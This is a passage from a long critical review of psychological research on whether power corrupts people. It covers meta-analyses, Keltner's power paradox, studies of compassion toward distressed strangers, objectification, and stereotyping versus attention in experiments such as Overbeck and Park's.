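Whether a disinhibited act is good or bad depends on the impulse behind it. A passenger who feels powerful may be quicker to shout at a train guard, but also to help a stranger who has collapsed while others wait for someone else to act. Disinhibition alone does not imply any of the five changes that count as corruption in this literature, although it could easily turn a selfish wish into self-serving conduct.

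The meta-analyses fit this distinction. In Wei and Jiao's data, power had nearly the same relation to speaking up and innovating as to aggression and dishonesty. The W. P. Carey School of Business reports that, in the larger analysis, power was associated with helping and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

Sabey compares power to caffeine and thinks it strengthens a person's existing tendencies. He therefore advises companies to choose or train people with good tendencies before giving them power. His data are compatible with this idea but do not establish it, because they average helping and aggression together. Power may instead push the same person toward generosity in one situation and selfishness in another. To test this, researchers need to measure people's tendencies first and then check whether power widens the differences between them.

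It is also hard to say whether power makes people more helpful on average, partly because researchers classify helping differently. Wei and Jiao treat sharing knowledge and cooperating as approach, but helping and donating as inhibition. Volunteering to train a new colleague could reasonably fit either category, and the choice affects whether a rise in helping supports or contradicts the theory.

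Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, avoided this problem by testing directly whether momentary power changes how much people help, give and cooperate. They combined 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found no significant effect overall. The effect depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. Power increased visible helping by 0.75 standard deviations and reduced hidden helping by 0.37, though the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. Power also increased helping by 0.72 when the appeal stressed what the helper would gain, but not when it stressed the benefit to others.

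The evidence is thin for this worrying pattern, which suggests that powerful people help when it makes them look good. Only ten effects concern visible helping, and four of those seem to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from an unpublished manuscript and once from a published article. The two versions list the same group sizes and percentages of women, and they supply the three largest of the ten effects.

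Their table also contains many entries that cannot be right as printed. One lists an effect of −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14, which should contain the estimate but does not. In such cases it is unclear whether power raised or lowered helping. The overall null result is plausible, given how far the individual studies disagree, but the errors make the exact figures hard to trust.

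### Who gains power

The power paradox is Keltner's claim that people gain power by attending to others and lose that attentiveness once they are powerful. He developed it for general readers in *The Power Paradox* (2016). In his account, people who are kind, generous and concerned with the common good rise because others trust and support them. According to The Marginalian's (2016) review of the book, power then makes even these people less kind, and their reputation suffers until they lose their power too.

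In *Fortune* (2016), Keltner illustrated the rise to power with a manager, Kelly, who sincerely thanks a research specialist, Jennifer. The thanks encourage Jennifer to cooperate more, and Kelly's reputation improves. Keltner regards reputation as a critical foundation of power, so in his account Kelly gains power by giving some to Jennifer.

The argument behind this example comes from the study of primates. A strong chimpanzee can beat any single rival, but two weaker ones can combine against him. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) reasoned that when subordinates can form alliances, they give power to individuals who advance the group's interests, and they restrain those who do not. Emerson's workers who agree to leave together have the same kind of leverage. People also gossip, which lets a group spread word that someone has behaved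 selfishly.

The evidence from human groups supports a weaker claim. Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues cite a 1977 study of a summer camp where outgoing children became the leaders. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which 48 fraternity members teased one another in groups of four. Peers saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether or not those teasers were established members. However, people who already have power may find it easier to tease playfully, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

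In a 2001 study, Anderson and colleagues followed groups as they formed in a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed residence hall. Keltner and colleagues report that in the fraternity and the sorority, extraverted members gained more standing among their peers. They see this as support for their theory because extraverts tend to engage with other people.

But extraversion is not the same as consideration for others. It combines sociability with energy, assertiveness and cheerfulness, and someone who dominates every conversation can be highly extraverted. Groups may simply notice people who talk a lot. To show that considerate people rise, researchers would need to measure consideration itself before a group has formed its hierarchy and see whether it predicts who gains power.

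The measure of power is also a problem. Anderson and colleagues asked group members to rate each other's influence, prominence and respect, much of which is status rather than control over anything. A kind employee may earn her colleagues' respect, but senior managers usually decide who gets promoted, and they may never hear what her colleagues say about her.

Keltner has also used ratings that could show who rises and who falls. *Nice People Gain Power, (Which Makes Them Less Nice)*, in the East Bay Express, reports that he asked students in a dormitory to rate everyone on their hall for respect, malicious gossip and rank in the informal hierarchy, and repeated the ratings eight or nine months later. Ratings like these could also test the second half of the paradox by showing whether the students who rose began to gossip more maliciously.

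### Cookies and expensive cars

Keltner's favourite illustration of the second half is an experiment with cookies. In PBS's *The science behind why power corrupts and what can be done*, he describes bringing three students together to write university policies and putting one of them in charge. Halfway through, the experimenters bring in five chocolate chip cookies. Each student takes one, and nobody wants to take the last. Keltner says the student in charge takes the fourth.

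Nobody ever published the experiment. An answer to the forum question *Is the story of the fourth cookie true* (2021) traces it to an unpublished 1998 manuscript by Ward and Keltner, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson first cited in 2003. According to the answer, an experiment of this kind did take place, but its details are now lost to faulty memory. Without them, nobody can know how many groups took part or how often the leader took the cookie, which would happen a third of the time by chance in a group of three.

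Even a reliable cookie experiment would be weak evidence that power corrupts. The fourth cookie belonged to nobody, and the leader may have thought it was a fair reward for extra responsibility, or may just have been less shy about taking it. Approach-inhibition theory predicts less shyness in anyone who feels free to act, so the result would fit disinhibition at least as well as a loss of concern for others.

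Keltner also uses evidence about wealth. Paul Piff and colleagues, working in Keltner's department at Berkeley, reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012). In two, observers stood at roads and judged drivers' social class from the make, age and appearance of their cars. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that drivers of high-status cars were four times as likely as others to cut off another vehicle at a four-way intersection, and three times as likely to cut off a pedestrian. The other five studies used decisions, tasks and questionnaires. Piff and colleagues argued that richer people behaved worse partly because they viewed greed more favourably.

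These findings have not held up well. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with larger samples and registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose an analysis after seeing the data. Neither study showed evidence that higher-status drivers behaved more selfishly. They also point to earlier failures to repeat two of the laboratory studies. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 2012 work. Two failed and one had mixed results. The mixed one, by Balakrishnan and colleagues in 2017, covered four studies and found no sign that attitudes to greed affected the relation between class and unethical behaviour.

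PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* describes a small effect in the opposite direction. Junhui Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies from 60 societies, with more than 2.3 million participants, and found that people of higher social class were slightly more helpful than others. One possible reason is that helping is less of a burden for richer people. Poorer people also have a reason to help, since they rely more on friends and neighbours when something goes wrong.

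Even if the 2012 results had held up, they would have been indirect evidence about power. A driver with an expensive car has money, which gives him personal control, but he has no more control over what happens to a pedestrian at the crossing than any other driver. He may also have been inconsiderate before he was rich. Experiments that give people power at random avoid both problems, and Zhu and colleagues found no general decline in helping across such experiments. The cookie and car studies therefore provide very little support for Keltner's claim that the same people become less considerate as they gain power.

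## Power and the response to other people's distress

If power makes people less considerate, this should be easiest to see when someone in front of them is suffering. Van Kleef, Oveis, Keltner and colleagues (2008) tested this with pairs of strangers in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They based their predictions on approach-inhibition theory, in which powerful people feel less negative emotion and have less need to adjust to others.

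### Strangers who talked about their suffering

The participants were 118 undergraduates, 70 women and 48 men, each paired at random with a stranger of the same sex. Partners sat about two feet apart and wore heart monitors, and the experimenter spoke to them by intercom from outside the room. Before they talked, each student rated their current mood and filled in the Sense of Power Scale, rating statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" from 1 to 7.

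Each student then thought of an event in the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain, wrote about it for three minutes and described it to the other student for about five minutes. A coin flip decided who spoke first. The listener's task was to understand the experience, and they could ask questions. About 30% of the stories were about death or serious illness, 20% about a conflict in a close relationship, such as a break-up, and 18% about a family conflict, such as a divorce. Others described loneliness, failure at university or bullying at school.

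After each story, the talker rated how disturbed, distressed and troubled they had felt. The listener rated their own distress on the same three words, and their compassion on three others (touched, compassion, sympathy). A listener who becomes upset when they hear about a divorce has caught some of the talker's distress, while one who feels sorry for the talker is responding with compassion.

Van Kleef and colleagues then estimated how closely the listener's feelings followed the talker's distress, expressed as a standardised slope. A slope of 0.36 for distress means that listeners whose talkers were one standard deviation more distressed were typically 0.36 standard deviations more distressed themselves, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the table, a low or high sense of power is one standard deviation below or above the average.

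| Listener's response to the talker's distress | Slope at a low sense of power | Slope at a high sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Calming response of the heart | −0.22 | 0.37 |

Only the slopes of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.37 differ significantly from zero. Listeners who felt less powerful became more upset and more compassionate as the talker's distress increased, while listeners who felt more powerful did not. Chance could easily have produced the slope of −0.19, so it is not good evidence that powerful listeners cared less about the more distressed talkers.

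The slope for each response changed significantly with the listener's sense of power. The change was only just significant for distress (*t* = 2.02, where about 1.98 was needed) and more clearly significant for compassion (*t* = 2.61).

According to the abstract, powerful participants felt less distress and less compassion, but the table supports only the narrower claim that their feelings did not follow the talker's. At an average sense of power, the slope for compassion is about 0.06, halfway between the two in the table, so these listeners were hardly more compassionate toward a very distressed talker than toward a mildly distressed one. The results could therefore mean that people who feel less powerful are unusually responsive, and not only that people who feel powerful are unusually cold. The "low" listeners were not powerless either, since they scored about 4.3 on the scale, slightly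 above the midpoint of 4.

### What the heart monitors and the talkers added

The heart measure was respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the quickening and slowing of the heartbeat with each breath. It increases when the vagus nerve slows the heart and calms the body. In an earlier experiment, it rose in women who were told to control their emotions while discussing a distressing film. Van Kleef and colleagues subtracted each listener's resting level from the level in the first two minutes of listening. Among powerful listeners, this calming response was stronger when the talker was more distressed.

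Talkers told somewhat more intense stories to the more powerful listeners (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), so milder stories do not explain why these listeners were less moved. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses rated the emotional intensity of each story from the recordings. The analysis adjusted for intensity, and the results were similar without the adjustment.

Yet the talkers felt less connected to powerful listeners (−0.20). This rating combined feeling connected, trusting the partner and feeling trusted by them. It is useful because it does not rely on the listeners' accounts of themselves, and people who like to seem strong may understate how upset they were. But the students rated their partners after each had been both talker and listener, so the ratings may partly reflect how the powerful partner told their own story.

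### Power without anyone to control

The two students in this study were strangers, and neither controlled anything the other wanted, such as money, tasks or grades, so neither had power over the other in Emerson's sense. The scale measured how powerful people generally feel in their relationships.

Van Kleef and colleagues think the result is more impressive because nothing in the room drew attention to power. But the study is weak evidence for a metamorphic effect, because the researchers did not give anyone power and something else about people who feel powerful may explain the difference. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that such people may already have better social networks and so less interest in a new friend. They defend the scale by pointing out that its scores correlate with people's actual standing in hierarchies and predict the same behaviour that assigning power produces in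 experiments. This evidence supports the scale as a measure of power, but it does not show that power caused the lack of compassion.

Causation could also run the other way. Van Kleef and colleagues note that people who show sadness appear weak and low in status, and that calm may therefore help powerful people keep their position. If so, calm may also help people gain power in the first place. A student may have been getting his way since school because other people's troubles rarely upset him.

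### Not noticing, not being moved, not wanting a friend

Powerful listeners seem to have noticed the talker's distress about as well as less powerful listeners did, though neither group judged it very accurately. The listeners had rated how distressed they thought the talker felt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the talkers' own. The correlation was 0.24 among the less powerful half of the listeners and 0.22 among the more powerful half.

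This is evidence against inattention but does not rule it out. When Van Kleef and colleagues used the full range of power scores, more powerful listeners' guesses followed the talkers' distress a little less closely (−0.14). That difference could be due to chance, but it is not much smaller than the −0.20 they found for listeners' distress. A larger study might have found that inattention plays some part.

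Before the conversations, powerful listeners reported more positive feelings, less distress and less compassion than other students did. If they did notice the other person's distress, their good mood may have protected them from it, but adjusting for these differences did not weaken the results.

The heart data suggest that powerful listeners noticed the distress and calmed themselves, though Van Kleef and colleagues call this idea speculative. The listeners' calming response increased as the talker's distress rose, whereas it should have stayed level if they had been indifferent from the start. People may calm themselves to help someone, as a nurse might with a frightened patient. But such a nurse would presumably still feel compassion, and the powerful listeners reported no more compassion when the talker was more distressed.

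The remaining explanation is that powerful people depend less on others and so have less reason to get close to them. After the conversations, the students rated how much they wanted to know their partner better, spend time together and become friends. Powerful students wanted this less (−0.27), and listeners who wanted it more also reported more distress and compassion. When the researchers adjusted for this wish, the slopes for distress and compassion among less powerful listeners fell close to zero, as did the slope for the calming response among powerful listeners.

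Van Kleef and colleagues favour this explanation, and their data fit it better than they fit the others. But the students rated their wish for friendship after the conversations, and feeling compassion for a stranger may make someone want to befriend her. Two of the five statements on the scale were also about whether the student already felt close to the partner and like friends, which are more like results of a moving conversation than reasons for being moved by it. To find out whether the wish for friendship comes first, researchers would need to measure or change it before anyone tells a story.

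Research on negotiation suggests that powerful people notice emotions without always responding to them. Van Kleef and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which weaker negotiators conceded more to angry opponents than to happy ones, while powerful negotiators made the same demands of both. In later work, powerful parties did respond to an opponent's emotion when this helped them reach their own goals.

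### Social distance as a rival explanation

In *The social distance theory of power* (2013), Magee and Smith started, as Emerson did, from unequal dependence. They argued that when one person depends more on the other, the less dependent person, who holds the power, feels more distant than the other does. A tenant, for example, has one landlord and good reason to learn his moods, while the landlord may have forty tenants and not remember her name.

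Magee and Smith used this idea to predict how power affects people's emotions, their openness to influence, and how they infer and respond to others' thoughts and feelings. They also argued that distance makes powerholders think more abstractly. When a tenant misses a payment, the landlord may think of the building's unpaid rent, while a neighbour thinks of a woman who has lost her job and so finds it easier to feel compassion.

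Approach-inhibition theory and social distance theory both predict that powerful listeners will be less moved by another person's distress, the former because they feel good and the latter because they have little need for the other person. Van Kleef and colleagues based their predictions on approach-inhibition theory, but their results fit social distance theory at least as well. The powerful listeners' good mood did not explain the effect, though their weaker desire for friendship may have.

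The two theories overlap, since people with plenty of resources usually depend less on others. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving two supervisors the same budget and freedom but making only one rely on a worker's goodwill to earn a bonus. Social distance theory implies that the supervisor who needs the worker will feel closer to him and respond more to his distress. Approach-inhibition theory gives less reason to expect a difference, although having to please the worker might also make the dependent supervisor more cautious.

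There is some evidence that power makes people feel distant from others. For example, most of Kipnis's supervisors with powers did not want to have coffee with a worker. Researchers had often used distance to explain the effects of power but had rarely tested whether power increases it, so Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues ran five experiments in *Power Increases Social Distance* (2012) and concluded that it does. *Status, power, and intergroup relations*, a review of the wider literature by Fiske, Dupree and colleagues, reports the same pattern whether people hold rank permanently or only briefly.

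But a powerholder can feel distant from someone and still feel sorry for them. A hospital director may hardly know the porters but still be shaken by one porter's bad news. To support the whole theory, researchers also have to show that distance causes the loss of compassion. The wish for friendship in Van Kleef's study is only indirect evidence of that.

### Whether power makes people worse at reading others

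Some psychologists think that power also makes people worse at working out what others see, know or feel. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked people to draw the letter E on their own forehead. Participants primed to feel powerful were more likely than those primed to feel powerless to draw an E that read correctly from their own point of view but looked backwards to anyone facing them. In two further experiments, powerful participants were less likely to take into account that other people did not know what they themselves knew.

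The forehead drawing became a well-known illustration of what power does, but Many Labs 3 (2016), which repeated ten psychological findings with large samples, did not find the effect. The drawing is also a poor measure of compassion, because someone may forget how a letter looks from the other side and still see that a friend is close to tears.

*Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, gives plausible reasons to expect power to make people either better or worse at reading others. A manager with many subordinates has little attention for each, and she may see no need to understand people whose pay she controls. But a manager who wants to do well or keep her position has good reason to understand her staff. People who read others well may also be more likely to become managers.

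Schmid Mast and her co-workers found in 2009 that power made people better at judging others accurately. They gave 76 people a powerful or powerless role in an interaction, primed 134 others with words, and asked another 96 to recall having or lacking power. Each study tested accuracy in a different way, and in all three the powerful participants were more accurate than the powerless ones, partly because they felt respected and proud. In a fourth study with 157 people, participants told to identify with an empathic style of leadership were more accurate than those told to identify with an egoistic one.

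A 2015 meta-analysis of high position and accuracy about other people found that the results depended on how researchers defined both. Some studies asked participants to infer others' feelings or traits, and some asked them to recall information about others.

| Kind of high position | Test of accuracy | Result for people in high positions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher social class | Standard tests of inference | More accurate |
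| Position assigned by the experimenter | Recall of what others said | More accurate |
| Position assigned by the experimenter | Inference during a live interaction | Less accurate, but the methods were doubtful |
| Empathic or responsible dominance as a personality trait | Inference | More accurate |
| Egoistic or aggressive dominance as a personality trait | Inference | Less accurate, but not significantly |

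Across all the studies of inference, power had no overall effect on accuracy. The result for live interactions is the most relevant to Van Kleef's study and the only one in which assigned power made people less accurate, but it also has the weakest methods. Live conversation is a difficult test of accuracy because a listener's score depends partly on how openly the other person shows their feelings. A manager may appear to read people badly because his subordinates are hiding their feelings from him.

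Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude that power by itself makes people neither more nor less accurate at reading others, and that it matters more whether they see their power as a responsibility or an opportunity. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than the evidence for the second, which relies partly on the empathic and egoistic leadership styles in their own fourth study.

People can recognize distress accurately without feeling compassion. A debt collector, for example, may hear that a caller is frightened and press harder because of it. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that powerful people may remember more about others because the information could be useful to them later. In that case, remembering more about someone would not be a sign of concern for them.

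### Watching a hand squeeze a ball

In *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi tested whether power affects motor resonance, the tendency of some brain networks to become active both when people do something and when they watch someone else do it. They used the recall manipulation to make some participants feel powerful and others powerless, and had a third group write about the day before. Participants then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic stimulation to gauge how excitable the motor cortex was. Obhi told the Rubin Museum that the response was low in people who had recalled having power and quite strong in those who had recalled lacking it.

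The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes this as evidence that feeling powerful can impede the brain's empathic functioning. That claim goes beyond the experiment, because nobody in the video was in pain or upset. People who respond less to a moving hand may also respond less to someone crying, but Hogeveen and his colleagues did not test this. The study also shares the weaknesses of other recall studies.

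### Compassion needs someone who shows distress

Van Kleef and colleagues could find an effect because the talkers' distress varied and the listeners could respond to it. They had asked the talkers to describe a painful event and convey how it felt. Most subordinates are not asked to do this. A clerk who is afraid of her manager may hide her distress from him, and approach-inhibition theory itself predicts that people without power hold back. If the manager then shows no compassion, a researcher cannot tell whether he is cold or has never seen her upset.

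Experiments on other effects of power do not need a target who shows distress. Kipnis could measure devaluation and social distance with invented workers, but he could not have tested whether power weakened the supervisors' compassion, because none of the workers showed distress. The same would be true of any target that never shows distress, however long someone had controlled it.

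## Seeing people as means to an end

A landlord who thinks of a late tenant as unpaid rent has begun to see her in terms of what she does for him. Deborah Gruenfeld, one of the psychologists behind approach-inhibition theory, suspected that power generally encourages this view of people. In 2008 she published six studies of objectification with Ena Inesi, Joe Magee and Adam Galinsky. *Objectification at Work* quotes Immanuel Kant, who described objectification as lowering a person to the status of an object. By that definition, it is unclear what the word could mean for something that people built as a tool.

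### Useful for what?

The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Gruenfeld and her colleagues first compared executives with MBA students, then ran five experiments in which they varied how powerful people felt and what goals they had. They measured how strongly participants were drawn toward someone and how much this depended on that person's usefulness to the participants' goals. Usefulness mattered more to people with power than to people with little power or people in a neutral comparison group. The second comparison suggests that the difference came from having power, not just from lacking it.

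Suppose a manager rates two colleagues from 1 to 7 on their usefulness to his project and on everything else about them. Emma gets 6 for usefulness and 2 for everything else, and Raj gets the reverse. If the manager gives the two ratings equal weight, Emma and Raj both average 4. If power raises the weight on usefulness to 0.8, Emma's score rises to 5.2 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2) and Raj's falls to 2.8. The manager now seeks out Emma and avoids Raj, though neither of them has changed.

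Unlike the workers Kipnis's supervisors devalued, Emma has gained from her manager's power. He may sincerely think she is the best person on his staff, but his interest in her may not outlast the project.

Power had this effect when a goal was active. Fast et al. (2012) summarize the finding as evidence that powerholders objectify others only when it helps them pursue a goal. This fits approach-inhibition theory, since a useful person is a kind of opportunity.

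The comparison of executives with MBA students is the weakest part of this evidence, since people who see others as useful may be more likely to become executives. Executives are also used to matching people to tasks, which may be a habit of the work and not an effect of power. The supplement to *Objectification at Work* gives some evidence against one plausible explanation for this habit, that work gives people more goals, or goals that require more help. About 200 people listed slightly fewer goals for work than for life outside it (5.1 against 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance). They said that both sets of goals were equally important and that they needed other people equally to reach them.

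The five experiments avoid the problem that people who become executives may already differ from others. It is debatable, though, whether they measured objectification in Kant's sense, which is treating people merely as means. A surgeon who prefers the most skilled anaesthetist to the most charming one is choosing by usefulness, but she is not necessarily treating him as an object. A powerful person who gives more weight to usefulness may have stopped caring about everything else, or he may only be concentrating on the job. Measuring whom he approaches cannot distinguish these possibilities, but the difference would show in how he treats a useful colleague who is exhausted and wants to go home.

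Subordinates may change too. Gruenfeld told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they start to think of themselves in terms of what they can do for others rather than what they want. She suggests that they talk openly with the boss about their own goals, though she admits that starting that conversation is harder for people with little power.

### Why a boss might not look closely

A manager who wants to use people well has to know what each of them can do. In 1993 the psychologist Susan Fiske argued that powerful people often don't know this, because they pay little attention to those below them and rely on stereotypes instead. Overbeck and Park, in *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (2001), list her three reasons before challenging her account. A boss usually has many employees, while each employee has one boss, so the boss can pay less attention to each. Employees depend on the boss for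 pay, assignments and evaluations, but the boss does not depend on them. Finally, dominant people may be both more inclined to stereotype and more likely to seek power.

The third reason is about who ends up in charge. The second is too strong for most workplaces. A boss who would struggle to replace her staff depends on them, as Emerson's rule implies, and by Fiske's reasoning she should then pay them more attention.

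*Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two ways in which a powerful person might stereotype. Powerholders stereotype by default when they overlook information that contradicts the stereotype, because they don't depend on the person and have no need to look further. They stereotype by design when they make an effort to attend to information that fits the stereotype, which Goodwin and colleagues traced to having control over the person. Rodriguez Bailon et al. (2000) add that powerholders may stereotype by design when they feel they must justify their judgements to others.

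In one experiment, Goodwin and colleagues gave some participants a 30% say in which high school students to hire as interns, and others no say. Everyone then read the applicants' files, two of which contained information that fitted stereotypes of Hispanic people. The researchers timed how long participants spent on each kind of information, and those with a say paid more attention to the stereotypical details. The experiment varied control over the applicants but not dependence on them, so it is evidence for stereotyping by design but does not test stereotyping by default.

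Reading time is an ambiguous measure, however. A reader may spend longer on a detail because she believes it, or because it seems odd or unfair. Overbeck and Park point out that a longer reading time does not show that she will remember the detail or accept it without question.

Another of the experiments tested what people base their liking for others on. Participants rated how much they liked various college majors and personality traits, and then learned the majors and traits of four people. Some participants would have power over these four, and others would be under their power. Those without power based their liking almost entirely on the traits, while those with power relied on majors and traits about equally. This is better evidence that power makes people judge others by category, although a student's major is a much milder category than ethnicity and may be a real clue to her interests.

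### Professors, students and the amateur golf circuit

Overbeck and Park doubted that inattention could be normal among bosses, since most of them need to know their staff to do their jobs. They tested individuation, which is noticing and remembering what is particular to each person. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 82 undergraduates to play either professors or students in what the participants thought was a live e-mail exchange. The researchers had written all the messages that participants received.

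Each participant dealt with four people, three times each. The professors received requests and decided whether to grant them, while the students made requests and received decisions. Every message contained one fact relevant to the request and one irrelevant fact. Jim Smith, for example, had left an assignment until the last minute and wanted to meet on Friday morning because he was playing golf that afternoon. He had once been on the amateur golf circuit. In the version where he was a professor, Dr. Smith had given out the assignment late and refused to meet on Friday because of the golf game. Each of the four had a consistent character. Jim was irresponsible, and of the others, one was rigid, one competent and one unintelligent.

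Afterwards the participants handed in their notes and wrote down every fact they could remember and whom it was about. They then saw all 24 facts and matched each to one of the four people. If Fiske was right, the students should have remembered more, because they needed the professors' goodwill.

The professors did much better. The table gives the average share of facts that participants got right in this experiment and the next two, with the powerful role first in each pair.

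| Task | Professors / students | Judges / attorneys | Judges / attorneys, with court memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling relevant facts | 48% / 13% | 45% / 21% | 78% / 59% |
| Recalling irrelevant facts | 20% / 12% | 24% / 17% | 31% / 29% |
| Matching relevant facts to people | 71% / 39% | 70% / 52% | 86% / 85% |
| Matching irrelevant facts to people | 59% / 42% | 61% / 45% | 84% / 78% |

The professors also recognised the four characters more clearly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trait the messages conveyed 1.95 points above its opposite, compared with 0.47 for the students. Unlike the students, they saw that some pairs were more alike than others.

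Overbeck and Park thought of two other explanations. Undergraduates might have found it dull to play students and exciting to play professors. The professors also had to read each message carefully enough to make a decision, while the students could skim the reply. So in the second experiment, 84 new participants played judges and attorneys, roles none of them had ever held. The attorneys had to summarise each judge's reply and say what they would do next.

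The judges still recalled and matched more facts than the attorneys, but their lead was smaller. In matching relevant facts, the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 18. The drop could be chance, since different people took part, but it would also be expected if novelty and the need to read carefully explained part of the first result. The judges rated the four people as slightly less alike than the attorneys did (3.62 against 3.82 on the seven-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

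These results challenge the idea that power by itself makes people inattentive. They also agree with the 2015 meta-analysis in which people whom experimenters had put in high positions recalled more of what others said. But they are a less direct test of Fiske's account than they seem. As Overbeck and Park acknowledge, the messages gave nobody an ethnicity or other social category to stereotype. And Fiske expected people without power to pay close attention because they need something from the powerful. An undergraduate playing an attorney with a fictional court date needs nothing from the judge and so, in Emerson's terms, hardly depends on him, even though participants in the weaker roles did report feeling much less powerful.

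When the powerful participants had to recall facts unprompted, most of their advantage was in facts relevant to the decision. They remembered that Jim had started late, which helps in deciding whether to give him a meeting, but were not much better than the students at remembering details such as his golfing past. They seem to have focused on what the task required, which is consistent with Gruenfeld's view. In the matching task, however, the professors and judges also did better than the weaker participants on irrelevant facts. This suggests less objectification, since they had evidently taken in more about each person than they needed.

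### When the judges also had to run the court

Real managers answer to their organisation as well as to their staff, so in their third experiment Overbeck and Park gave 86 participants six administrative memos along with the e-mails. In one memo, Judge Harris was about to retire after 20 years, and the court had to decide whether to hear family cases only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Judges made and explained these decisions. Attorneys read and summarised the judges' decisions, so they had similar reading but no responsibility for the outcome.

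The judges said they had given 47% of their concern to the memos, while the attorneys said they had given 36%. The judges spent an average of 231 seconds per e-mail, and the attorneys spent 562. The judges still recalled more of the relevant facts, but they were no longer clearly better at matching facts to people. This time the attorneys noticed which people had more in common, and the judges did not. Overbeck and Park concluded that responsibility for an organisation can make powerful people lose track of who did what, even while they remember what happened.

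The table supports a more cautious reading. The judges' lead in matching facts disappeared, but their scores were higher than in the previous experiment, up from 70% to 86% for relevant facts. The attorneys improved far more, from 52% to 85%. Overbeck and Park had shortened the e-mail exchange to make room for the memos, so participants had to track three people and six messages instead of four people and twelve messages. With both groups getting about 85% right, neither had room to do much better than the other. The judges also distinguished the people's characters more sharply than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had.

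The best evidence that the memos did some harm is that the judges failed to see who had more in common, and did worse at this than the attorneys. But this result comes from ratings of just three pairs of people, and the corresponding result in the second experiment was too weak to count. A firmer test would have given all the judges the same e-mails but only some of them the memos.

Overbeck and Park checked whether a heavier mental load could explain the result. In a further study, participants kept a string of digits in mind while they worked, and power had nearly the same effects as in the first two experiments. They concluded that extra work interferes with attention to people only when that work is important to the powerholder's role. If so, working on the budget could make a court administrator less attentive to her clerks, but a noisy office could not.

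The third experiment also suggests that reading time, which Goodwin and colleagues used to measure attention, can be misleading. The judges spent less than half as long on the e-mails as the attorneys did but remembered more of them, and Overbeck and Park found no correlation between reading time and how well participants told people apart. Reading time alone would have made it look as though the judges were neglecting the attorneys.

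### Knowing people and judging them fairly

Some evidence from workplaces supports Fiske's view. In *Power can increase stereotyping*, Phillips and Guinote gave hotel managers and their subordinates information about a person, some of it consistent with a stereotype and some not, and asked how well the person would suit a job. The subordinates paid more attention than the managers to details specific to the person, though the two groups may also have differed in age and hiring experience.

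The two lines of research may disagree partly because they put participants in different situations. Phillips and Guinote's managers, like the participants in Goodwin's internship experiment, judged someone they knew only from written information, while Overbeck and Park's professors had to answer messages from the people they were judging. Overbeck and Park also expect the type of organisation to matter. Managers in a school or law firm, which depends on what particular people can do, have more reason to know their staff than managers in a factory that treats workers as interchangeable. Bosses who rely on reward and punishment may also have less need to know their staff than bosses who rely on persuasion or expertise. The e-mail experiments did not test these predictions.

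A boss who knows an employee well may still treat her unfairly. Overbeck and Park compare two American lawsuits that Fiske had discussed. In one, a welder at Jacksonville Shipyards sued over a workplace that was hostile and demeaning to women. Overbeck and Park think this case fits Fiske's account, because the men in charge seem to have seen her as a woman rather than as an individual worker. In the other, Ann Hopkins sued the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, where her superiors thought her dress and manner were not feminine enough. Overbeck and Park argue that these superiors knew very well what Hopkins was like as an individual and held it against her because it did not fit their idea of a woman.

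## When power makes people more responsible

Ann Hopkins's superiors knew her well and still judged her unfairly, so knowing people well does not guarantee that powerholders will treat them fairly. Much depends on what the powerholders want. Given a larger budget, a head of department who has always wanted to help poorer students might spend it on bursaries, while one who cares about her standing might refurbish her office. According to the amplifier view, power lets people act on wishes they already had, whereas the corruption view is that power makes people more selfish whatever they were like before. Sturm and Antonakis lean toward the amplifier view. They write that power gives people the freedom to express themselves, and that individual differences may therefore determine whether its effects are good or bad.

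The two views predict different patterns. Suppose pairs of people in a study divide ten dull tasks, and that without power, generous and selfish participants each take five. If power amplifies people's existing tendencies, generous participants with power might take six and selfish ones four. If power corrupts, both might take four.

Averages cannot always distinguish these patterns. If three-quarters of participants are selfish, the amplifier view predicts an average of 4.5 tasks, which looks like mild corruption even though power has not changed what anyone wants. Sabey's averages had this weakness, so a useful test measures people's tendencies before giving them power.

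### People who differed before they had power

In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001), Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested whether the effects of power depend on how people approach relationships. They compared communally oriented people, who pay attention to what others need, with exchange-oriented people, who expect to get back about as much as they give. With power, the communal participants took on more of the work and the exchange-oriented participants took on less.

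The amplifier view predicts this pattern, but another reading is possible. According to Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, these researchers primed participants with word puzzles containing terms such as "boss" and "control". "Boss" may remind one person of duties and another of privileges. If so, the experiment showed what people had learned to associate with power, not necessarily what they would do if they controlled someone's pay.

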